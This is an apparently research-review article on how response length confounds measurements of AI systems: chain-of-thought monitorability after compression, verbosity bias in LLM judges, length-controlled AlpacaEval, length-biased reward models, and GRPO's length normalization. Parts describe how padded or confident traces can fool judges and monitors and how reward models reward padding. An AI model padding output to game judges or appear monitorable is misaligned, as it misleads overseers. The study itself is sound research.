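The GPQA traces come from the one experiment in which rewarding length alone was competitive. The researchers first compressed the traces of gpt-oss-120b, then tried to restore the lost monitorability. A language-model judge scored each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the trace contained all the reasoning behind the answer. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two.

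On GPQA Diamond, the full method regained 56.3% of the monitorability lost to compression and kept 80.2% of the token savings. Compression had cut the median trace length from 881 tokens to 261, and this training raised it to 384. The table compares the method with the length reward, using mean token counts for GPQA Diamond and medians for the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score before compression | Compressed | Full method | Length reward |
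|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.794 | 3.480 (331 tokens) | 3.657 (515) | 3.702 (754) |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.872 (89 tokens) | 3.908 (119) | 3.934 (180) |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.628 (1,255 tokens) | 3.685 (1,637) | 3.797 (2,037) |

The length reward regained 70 to 72% of the lost score on each benchmark, more than the full method did, but it kept only 46% of the token savings on MMLU-Pro and 44% on AIME, compared with 82.2% and 72.5% for the full method. The full method gained more per added token on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, but this could just reflect diminishing returns, since the length reward added more tokens and the score can't exceed 4. On AIME, the length reward gained more both in total and per added token.

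Length probably matters more here because compression had removed steps, and restoring them makes the trace longer. One MMLU-Pro question asks which of ten statements about neural networks is true. The compressed model wrote that many were false and picked the right one, while the retrained model went through each statement. The longer trace's higher coverage score is justified, so length is a mediator in this case, and controlling for it would hide part of the improvement from retraining.

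Unlike the other control groups, the one in this experiment was also rewarded for correct answers. That gave it an incentive to use the extra length for useful reasoning, so its success may not be due to the length reward alone. Longer traces were also not always easier to monitor. When the researchers removed their method's penalty on changed outputs, the average GPQA trace grew from 515 to 1,931 tokens, but the monitorability score was 0.21 points lower and accuracy fell from 46.6% to 27.4%.

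The same paper also measures the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly changes the probability of the model's final answer. This share rises with length almost by construction, because a longer trace has more chances to contain such a passage, much as it is more likely to mention a hint by chance. On ethical-judgment questions with a cue in the prompt, training raised the share from 24% to 32% in gpt-oss-20b, even though the frequency of such passages fell from 8.6% to 5.9%. The average trace grew from 35 sentences to 78.

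### Gains from ordinary reinforcement learning

Monitorability can also improve when nobody trains for it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitorability rose during the early steps of two large reinforcement learning runs. Reinforcement learning often lengthens traces, so length might explain these gains too.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied such gains in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-4B. They rewarded only correctness and proper formatting, and measured monitorability with g-mean², mostly on hint tests. In the first 300 steps, training on instruction-following tasks raised monitorability by an average of 0.17, but training on science questions raised it by only 0.06. Gains were smaller after that, and training on mathematics alone lowered monitorability by 0.04. Adding a stage of instruction-following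 tasks after general training raised Qwen3-4B's peak score from 0.542 to 0.639.

Xiong and colleagues examined length by training the DeepSeek model on the same mathematics problems with three different limits on response length. The table gives the model's g-mean² on each type of test.

| Limit in training (tokens) | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
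| 6,144 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The average fell when the limit was raised, whereas it should have risen if the gains came simply from writing more. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a higher limit encourages rambling, redundant reasoning that is harder to monitor. A low limit puts pressure on length, like the fixed budget that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested, so this is another case in which moderate pressure didn't make a model harder to monitor.

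The experiment caps length during training but doesn't compare traces of equal length, so it can't show how much of the gain from instruction-following tasks, for example, would remain if traces were equally long before and after training. The cap also changes what the model learns from, because correct reasoning that runs past 4,096 tokens earns no reward under the lowest limit but can earn the full reward under the highest. A control group trained with a length reward, or a comparison of traces within a shared range of lengths, would separate the gain from the change in length more directly.

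Xiong and colleagues offer two other explanations for the gains. Models with higher scores tended to be more certain of each next token, and they attended more to the prompt while reasoning and while answering, but their answers tended to attend less to the trace. A model that attends more to the prompt may mention a hint from the prompt more often without relying more on its written reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could give a false sense of monitorability, which a control for length would not detect.

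Both models were easier to monitor on small logic puzzles than on large ones, and on easier science questions than on GPQA. Models also tend to write longer traces on harder tasks, so a comparison that pooled these tasks would confound the effect of length with that of difficulty.

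## Judges that prefer longer answers, and length-controlled win rates

When an answer can't be checked against a key, evaluators often use pairwise judging, in which a person or a language model reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Language-model judges also scored traces in several of the experiments above, so a judge that favours long text could make wordy reasoning look better than it is. However, most of the evidence on how length affects judges concerns final answers, and it may not carry over to reasoning traces, which are less polished and often include abandoned attempts.

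### When a preference for length is a bias

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. A judge that chooses the longer answer isn't always biased, because that answer may contain more of what the reader wants. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides quality into two parts. Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency, which don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

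In one test of length bias, GPT-4 judged its own ordinary answers against versions written under other instructions. Answers repeated three times lost more often than they won. Detailed answers won 65.8% of the time and concise ones 16.0%. The judge therefore seems to have rewarded added information more than added words.

People also preferred the detailed answers, choosing them 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%, a gap as wide as GPT-4's. A correction that removed the whole effect of length would therefore also remove something people value.

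How much text is useful depends on the question. For *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) collected 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough, such as a request for the capital of Australia. They measured how far 76 chat models exceeded the shortest sufficient answer, and the typical excess varied about tenfold between models. On prompts like these, a judge that rewards extra text is probably biased.

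### Estimating the win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval uses a version of GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, an early GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition. In the original version of the benchmark, telling the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%.

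Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced a corrected score, the length-controlled win rate. It estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins})=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh(\Delta/s)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

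The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The model term compares the evaluated model $m$ with the baseline $b$. In the length term, $\Delta$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function levels off, so lengthening an already long answer has little further effect. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

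To get the corrected score, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate}=100\cdot E_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

As an invented example, suppose that the model term is −0.4, $\phi$ is 1 and the instruction term is 0, and that the model's answer to one instruction is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the model's predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(0.36)$, or 59%. Without the length term it is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%, so the model is predicted to win only because its answer is longer.

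The correction made the score much harder to game. The baseline's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The correction also changed the rankings. An older GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A fine-tuned Mistral model from Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places.

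Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. That improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the users may themselves favour long answers.

Length instructions can still change a model's length-controlled win rate. Claude 2.1 scored 18.2% when prompted to be concise and 30.3% when prompted to be detailed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that another model's score varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length. A model told to be brief may also leave out useful content, so these differences aren't necessarily a flaw in the metric.

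Dubois and colleagues treat length as an unwanted mediator, so their score estimates the effect of the model on the win rate with length held fixed. A company choosing a model for its users needs the total effect, including the part due to length. The uncorrected win rate captures this if the judge's preference for longer answers is about as strong as the users'.

The regression also assumes that the effect of length can be separated from other reasons for losing. It estimates that effect by comparing a model's longer answers with its shorter ones, but the shorter ones may also have less useful content. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the problem by deliberately cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. In the resulting data, short answers almost always lost and full-length ones often won, so the regression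 attributed the losses to length. The correction raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps $\phi$ small reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

Even without an attack, the corrected score depends on extrapolation if a model always writes far less than the baseline.

### Matching the length of the reference answer

Hu and colleagues avoid extrapolation by changing the baseline's answer, which they call the reference. For their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote reference answers in five length bands, each 200 words wide, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge then compares each answer from the model under test with a reference in the same length band.

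The judge now compares two real answers, but the reference answer is no longer the original one. AlpacaEval's original references average 363 words, and a reference written to fit within 200 words may leave out useful material. The length bands are also wide enough to match an answer of 210 words with one of 390.

The table gives win rates for GPT-4's answers under three instructions. The third asked for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical.

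| Instruction | People, original references | People, matched references | GPT-4 as judge, matched references | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 55.4% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 49.4% |

Hu and colleagues argue that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable because it differs from people's choices by 7 to 24 points. That comparison uses the first column, where the answers differ in length. The length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate preferences at equal length, so the second column is the fairer standard, and there it is off by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. GPT-4 with matched references comes within 1.2 points of people's choices each time, though it has the advantage of using the same references as people did.

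They also used matching to study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO made the answers of three Tülu 2 models 39 to 45% longer. It raised their win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 points against the original references and by 3.2 to 7.0 points against matched ones. So 68 to 84% of the gain remained, which suggests that DPO improved the answers as well as lengthening them. This split between quality and length is approximate because average length rose from around 200 words to around 275, so many answers must have moved into the next length band, where they were compared with a different reference.

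### Two conflicting measurements from 2026

Two recent studies of verbosity bias got very different results. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that some judges strongly prefer padded answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no relation between length and verdict in any of 21 judges, including models released in early 2026.

Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a short answer to each of 50 questions, then a longer version meant to add no new facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

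Norman and colleagues took 2,391 pairs of ordinary model answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, and correlated the difference in length with the judge's verdict. Their study included all five of Soumik's judges, so the choice of judges can't explain the disagreement.

| Judge | Bias score, plain prompt | Bias score, prompt asking for reasoning and a rubric | Correlation on ordinary pairs |
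|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 0.0035 |

The difference in scale can't explain it either. The correlation would equal the bias score if every pair had the same gap in length, the longer answer came first half the time, and the judge never called a tie.

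The pairs are a more likely explanation. Padding changes length while keeping the facts roughly fixed. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer may be more complete or may just ramble, and a judge biased toward length can still choose a short answer that is clearly better. The correlation therefore depends on both the judge's bias and how length relates to quality in that set of answers. It could be near zero for a biased judge if the longer answers tended to be worse, or well above zero for an unbiased judge if they tended to be better.

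Even so, the correlations are surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, sampling error alone would typically be about 0.02, twice the largest of the 21 values. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so one possible cause is that the calculation recorded verdicts by position but did not reverse the sign of the length difference for the second order. The two orders would then cancel out. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would let others check this. They also warn against generalizing, since they used a single prompt and switched off or limited the judges' own reasoning.

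Soumik used only 50 pairs, so the margin of error is up to 0.28 in either direction. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent with no preference, while those for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are not. In 16 of the pairs, the intended expansion was shorter than the original answer. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the longer answer wasn't always the padded one.

The apparent difference between model families depends partly on the prompt. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step and score the answers against a rubric, all five favoured the longer answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), however, found that judges were more robust to verbosity and other biases when they reasoned before the verdict. That study used a model's built-in thinking mode, which may work differently from asking for reasoning in the prompt.

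Soumik's second test used 25 pairs, each made up of a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88% of pairs. This shows that they don't ignore missing content, but a judge that always chose the longer answer would score 100%.

A judge's preference for formatting can also be mistaken for a preference for length. When Soumik gave the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings and lists, four of the five preferred markdown, by margins of 0.40 to 0.76. If longer answers also contain more formatting, a study that measures only length will attribute the effect of formatting to length.

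### Judges shown the reasoning

Pairwise tests of final answers don't show how a reasoning trace affects a judge's verdict. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this by having judges mark the same answers as correct or incorrect with and without the trace. The answering model, Qwen3-8B, got 23.2% of the 500 factual questions right. The table converts the paper's figures into shares of the wrong answers and shares of the correct answers.

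| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: without / with trace | Correct answers rejected: without / with trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% / 86% | 16% / 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% / 29% | 11% / 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% / 23% | 9% / 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% / 8% | 9% / 44% |

The trace led the weakest judge to accept most wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the trace to catch errors, but also became much more likely to reject a correct answer. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and traces, every judge, including the stronger ones, accepted more answers after reading the traces.

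An easy benchmark can hide this problem. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B answered 94% of the questions correctly. Showing the trace raised the same model's accuracy as a judge of those answers from 75.2% to 94.6%, because it accepted 99% of them, including wrong ones.

These results show the effect of having a trace, whatever its length. Tu and colleagues came closer to isolating length in a follow-up test, where they inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into each trace, such as a statement about the Earth's orbit. Nearly every judge then accepted fewer answers. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% with the sentences at the start and to 39.2% with them at the end. Extra length doesn't persuade these judges when the added text is plainly off topic, but padding that looks like relevant reasoning might have a different effect.

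Borisov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with that kind of padding, by Chiang and Lee (2024). The questions needed no calculation because the prompt already contained the answer. GPT-4 judges still tended to prefer long answers full of calculation, even when the long answer was wrong and the short one was right.

A balanced test of whether a judge prefers longer reasoning needs some pairs in which the longer reasoning is correct and some in which the shorter reasoning is correct. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes both types. A judge that chooses correctly more often when the correct reasoning is longer prefers length, even if its overall accuracy is high.

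### Whether longer explanations raise people's confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest experiment with people, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Each question came with one of nine explanations, which combined three levels of stated certainty with three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

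People were most confident after long explanations, less confident after short ones, and least confident after the briefest. But the longer text did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference.

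The experimenters varied the explanation for the same questions, so difficulty can't account for the rise in confidence. The longer explanations also gave more reasons, so length wasn't the only thing that changed. But if those reasons had been useful evidence, they should have improved people's ability to spot wrong answers. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and specialists might have made better use of the reasons.

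*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), whose raters included GPT-4o, reports a similar pattern. Average confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 with the least information to 3.90 with the full explanation, but confidence also tracked accuracy more closely with the full explanation.

These experiments used explanations written for a reader, but a raw trace may affect people differently. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study, some participants became more doubtful after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitations, although most said understanding the reasoning increased their trust. The questions were easy, and participants judged the answer correctly in 17 of 18 cases with the raw trace, so the study couldn't show whether the trace improved their judgement.

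People may also overlook what a short trace leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed participants chains of thought with deliberate flaws and found that the participants rarely noticed omissions. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer. Readers could therefore continue to trust a trace even if compression removed important steps.

None of these studies gave people shorter and longer versions of the same reasoning trace. Researchers could do this with Wang and Reid's concise and wordy rewrites. They could show each reader one version, ask how likely the answer is to be correct, and compare both confidence and AUC between the versions.

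## Rewards that depend on length: reward models, step scores and training algorithms

A preference for long answers matters more in training than in evaluation, because training moves a model towards whatever earns a high score. Even without a deliberate length penalty, length can affect training through the model that assigns the reward, the formula that turns rewards into updates, or the choice of example traces.

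### Reward models that score whole answers

A reward model learns from human preferences to give each answer a numerical score. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues drew attention to the tendency of reward models to score longer answers higher. Models trained on those scores became wordier. Developers have since curated their preference data to remove this bias.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on GSM8K questions. Each question had a concise correct solution, a wrong one of similar length (both under 190 words on average), and a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. They counted how often each reward model scored the concise and padded versions above the wrong solution. Without a length bias, the two rates should be equal.

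| Reward model | Concise version wins | Padded version wins | Padded version wins, after correction | Correlation of reward with length on RewardBench2, before / after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 0.61 / 0.07 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 0.47 / 0.50 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 0.37 / 0.44 |
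| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.27 / 0.31 |

DeBERTa strongly favoured padding, while the four newer models penalized it. Fein and colleagues suggest that the curated data overcorrected the original bias. AllenAI's model preferred the correct solution 81% of the time when it was concise, but only 56% when it was padded.

Their correction works on the reward model's internal activity. They subtract the average activity on concise solutions from the average on padded ones, which gives a direction $p$ associated with length. They scale $p$ to length 1 and remove it from the activity $h$ before the model computes its score:

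$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

The correction narrowed the gap between concise and padded solutions in all five models. In DeBERTa, it removed the bias but left accuracy near chance, so the model's apparent skill with padded solutions had come almost entirely from their length.

In contrast, the last column of the table shows that all five models gave longer answers higher rewards on RewardBench2, which covers many kinds of task. In the four newer models, the correlation between length and reward rose slightly after the correction. But the correlation is calculated across answers to different prompts, and longer answers may also be more complete, so a positive correlation doesn't show that a reward model would reward padding.

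Fein and colleagues also tested the correction on 512 AlpacaEval prompts they hadn't used to build it. They computed a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to 293 other prompts, and each reward model then chose the best of 64 answers to each of the 512. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five models. The longest and shortest answers may differ in content as well as length, so the correction may have removed more than a preference for length. On new GSM8K questions, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

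An earlier correction by Huang and colleagues estimates how reward varies with length over a whole set of answers and subtracts the trend. On the AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average strength of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average within a prompt was 0.116, slightly higher than with no correction. Only the correlation within a prompt affects a reward model's choice among answers to that prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang's correction lowered the accuracy of the chosen GSM8K answers by 3.6 points for one reward model. The two papers share several authors, who also developed the competing correction, so an independent test would be useful.

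### Scores for individual steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which lets developers reward sound reasoning as well as correct answers. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, tested whether step length affects these scores. They lengthened steps from an existing dataset without changing their meaning or correctness, either by duplicating text or by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite it in more words. The longer versions consistently scored higher. Because they contained the same reasoning as the originals, differences in reasoning quality can't explain the result. The paper plots scores against lengths but doesn't give an average effect, so the size of the bias is unclear.

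Zheng and colleagues call length a confounder. In their causal diagram, however, the step determines its own length, which then affects the score, so length is a mediator. They want to remove this route and keep the one that runs through correctness. Their corrected score for a step $x$ is

$$r^*(x)=r(x)\,\sigma(b(x))-c\,\sigma(b(x))-\alpha\,\ell(x).$$

Here $r(x)$ is the process reward model's score and $\ell(x)$ is the step's length. The last term is a fixed penalty on length. The bias estimator $b$ is a second network meant to capture wordy style as well as length, and $\sigma$ again keeps the estimator's output between 0 and 1. Random noise in the estimator's input makes it harder for the network to use the step's content.

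The two networks can be trained together. The training objective penalizes correlation between $r$ and length, encourages correlation between $b$ and length, and trains the product $r\,\sigma(b)$ to predict whether the step is correct.

The first two terms of the corrected score equal $(r-c)\,\sigma(b)$, so a larger bias estimate raises the score when $r$ is greater than $c$. The training objective uses the square of the correlation between $b$ and length, so $b$ may rise or fall as steps get longer. Only the fixed penalty is certain to lower a longer step's score, and the case for the estimator depends on how well it works in practice.

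Zheng and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write 16 solutions per question, then used each version of the score to pick one of them. GSM-Plus is a harder variant of GSM8K.

| Version | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on GSM-Plus | Average length, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44.8% | 71.0% | 440 |
| Length penalty only | 44.8% | 71.5% | 398 |
| Bias estimator only | 44.8% | 71.5% | 414 |
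| Bias estimator with joint training, no penalty | 48.2% | 73.2% | 366 |
| Both, without joint training | 48.0% | 72.1% | 315 |
| Both, with joint training | 49.2% | 73.8% | 258 |

The penalty alone shortened the chosen solutions but barely changed accuracy. (The paper gives both 43.2% and 44.8% for its accuracy on MATH-500, but only 44.8% fits the reported average.) Zheng and colleagues suggest that a penalty alone can remove useful steps along with redundant ones. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose only when they combined the estimator with the penalty, with joint training or with both.

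Length also matters when step scores are combined. The study rated a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step, so adding a step can lower the rating but never raise it. An uncorrected model that favours long steps would therefore rate solutions higher when they put the same reasoning into a few long steps.

### How GRPO divides by length

Even a reward that depends only on correctness can favour certain lengths, because of how the training algorithm uses it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, samples a group of $G$ responses to each question. It then computes an advantage for each response, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group. Leaving out a rule that limits the size of updates, training maximizes

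$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\rho_{i,t},\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for response $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage and $L_i$ is its length in tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current model divided by its probability when the response was sampled. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, divided by the response's length.

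Suppose two of four responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other two earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The table shows the weight on each token.

| | 100-token response | 1,000-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Training discourages each token of the long wrong response only a tenth as much as each token of the short one. It also reinforces each token of a short correct response more than each token of a long one. The division therefore pushes correct responses to be shorter and wrong ones to be longer.

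Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in their paper *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They also found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response's length. This matches the objective of maximizing expected reward, because a response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, not their average. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solved.

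Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both algorithms, responses grew longer as reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed, while with Dr. GRPO their length levelled off. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong responses than the one trained with GRPO, at about the same accuracy. Dr. GRPO also changes how much weight each question gets, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in length came from removing the division by length. The change in weights could have affected length too, because questions that a model almost never solves tend to draw long responses.

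Other work supports the direction of the effect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of another fine-tuning method and found that the one trained on both wrong and correct responses produced longer outputs. *R²PO* (2026) compared early and later stages of GRPO training on 100 GSM8K questions. The average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while the average correct one stayed at 212. This change is small and must be based on a small number of wrong answers.

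The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the pushes towards shorter correct responses and longer wrong ones partly offset each other. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias as fairly minor in GRPO for this reason, but larger in GSPO, a variant that applies the limit on updates to whole responses.

Removing the division by length doesn't seem to change conclusions about accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) studied how correct and wrong responses each contribute to training, and found the same accuracy trends when it repeated the experiments with the unbiased version of GRPO.

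DAPO, another widely used algorithm, divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the group. Within a group, each token's weight is then proportional to its response's advantage, so tokens in a long wrong response are no longer penalized less than tokens in a short one.

### Whether growing traces show growing ability

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses became steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason, for example by checking its own work. The bias in GRPO is a rival explanation. Training time is also a confounder, because accuracy and length can both rise over a training run without one causing the other.

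Liu and colleagues showed this problem in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model given extra mathematics training. Under GRPO, its accuracy and response length rose together, which could easily be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning. Under Dr. GRPO, length grew less and accuracy still improved, so most of the extra length was apparently unnecessary.

But the bias probably doesn't explain all of R1-Zero's growth in response length. The table gives the average response length, in characters, for R1-Zero and its base model on 500 MATH questions.

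| | Base model | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong responses | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Correct responses grew eightfold, although the division by length favours short correct responses. Wrong responses were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones both before and after training, whereas a strong bias should have widened that ratio. These comparisons are imperfect. R1-Zero solved many questions that the base model got wrong, so its correct responses include answers to harder questions, which draw longer traces. It could also have learned to write more on questions it failed and then done the same on those it solved.

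R1-Zero's longer responses also contained more self-reflection, but self-reflection was a poor sign of accuracy. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question that had drawn some self-reflection, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without self-reflection. In nearly half of the comparisons, those with self-reflection were no more accurate. The base model also showed some self-reflection before any reinforcement learning.

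Whether responses grow or shrink during training also depends on the task and the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO made responses shrink almost to nothing, because the model could earn the reward without writing out its reasoning. Adding a reward for the reasoning process but no length penalty made them grow without limit. Neither trend measures reasoning ability. Researchers could test whether a model needs its longer traces by limiting it to the length it used earlier in training and measuring how much of its accuracy gain remains.

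### Choosing training traces by their probability

Length can also bias training before any reward is involved. Developers often train a model on traces written by stronger models. Some choose the traces to which the model being trained already assigns a high average log probability, because they expect it to learn best from text that resembles its own. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that this rule favours traces with long steps.

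The first token of a step is often hard to predict, because the reasoning could continue in several directions. The tokens after it are usually easier. For a trace with $S$ steps and $T$ tokens, the average log probability is

$$\bar{s}=\frac{S}{T}\,f+\left(1-\frac{S}{T}\right)d,$$

where $f$ is the average for first tokens and $d$ is the average for all the others. Longer steps reduce the share of first tokens, $S/T$, which raises the average even if $f$ and $d$ stay the same.

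Two steps that both begin with "But again" illustrate this. The first has 8 tokens and an average log probability of −2.15, and the second has 67 tokens and an average of −0.41. Their first tokens have log probabilities of −6.69 and −5.48. Without those tokens, the averages would be about −1.51 and −0.33, and the gap would shrink by only about a third, from 1.74 to about 1.17. The next few tokens are also hard to predict, and a long step dilutes their effect too.

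Wang and colleagues collected 20 traces for each of 800 mathematics problems, five from each of four models, and used several versions of the rule to select five per problem. Almost all the traces had correct answers. The selected traces had longer steps but were shorter overall, averaging about 9,800 tokens compared with 15,400 for the rest. Yet average log probability tended to rise with total length within each source model. This reversal, another case of Simpson's paradox, probably comes from differences between the source models, since the one with the longest steps had much higher log probabilities than the other three.

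Their first fix, ASLEC-DROP, leaves out the first token of every step and uses $d$ as the score. The second, ASLEC-CASL, keeps the information in the first tokens but tries to remove the effect of how many there are. It fits the regression

$$\bar{s}=\beta_1 f+\beta_2 d+\gamma\,\frac{S}{T}+\varepsilon$$

and ranks traces by $\bar{s}-\gamma S/T$. Across all the traces, $\gamma$ was −0.68. A trace whose share of first tokens was 5 percentage points higher therefore lost 0.034 from its average, equivalent to a 3.3% lower probability for each token.

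Both fixes made the step lengths of selected and rejected traces much more similar. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 4,000 traces chosen in different ways.

| Traces chosen | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average log probability | 15.8% | 59.4% |
| Random | 24.2% | 73.2% |
| Shortest | 20.8% | 71.2% |
| Longest | 26.7% | 77.8% |
| Highest ASLEC-DROP score | 28.3% | 77.8% |
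| Highest ASLEC-CASL score | 30.8% | 80.0% |
| Lowest ASLEC-CASL score | 28.3% | 77.4% |

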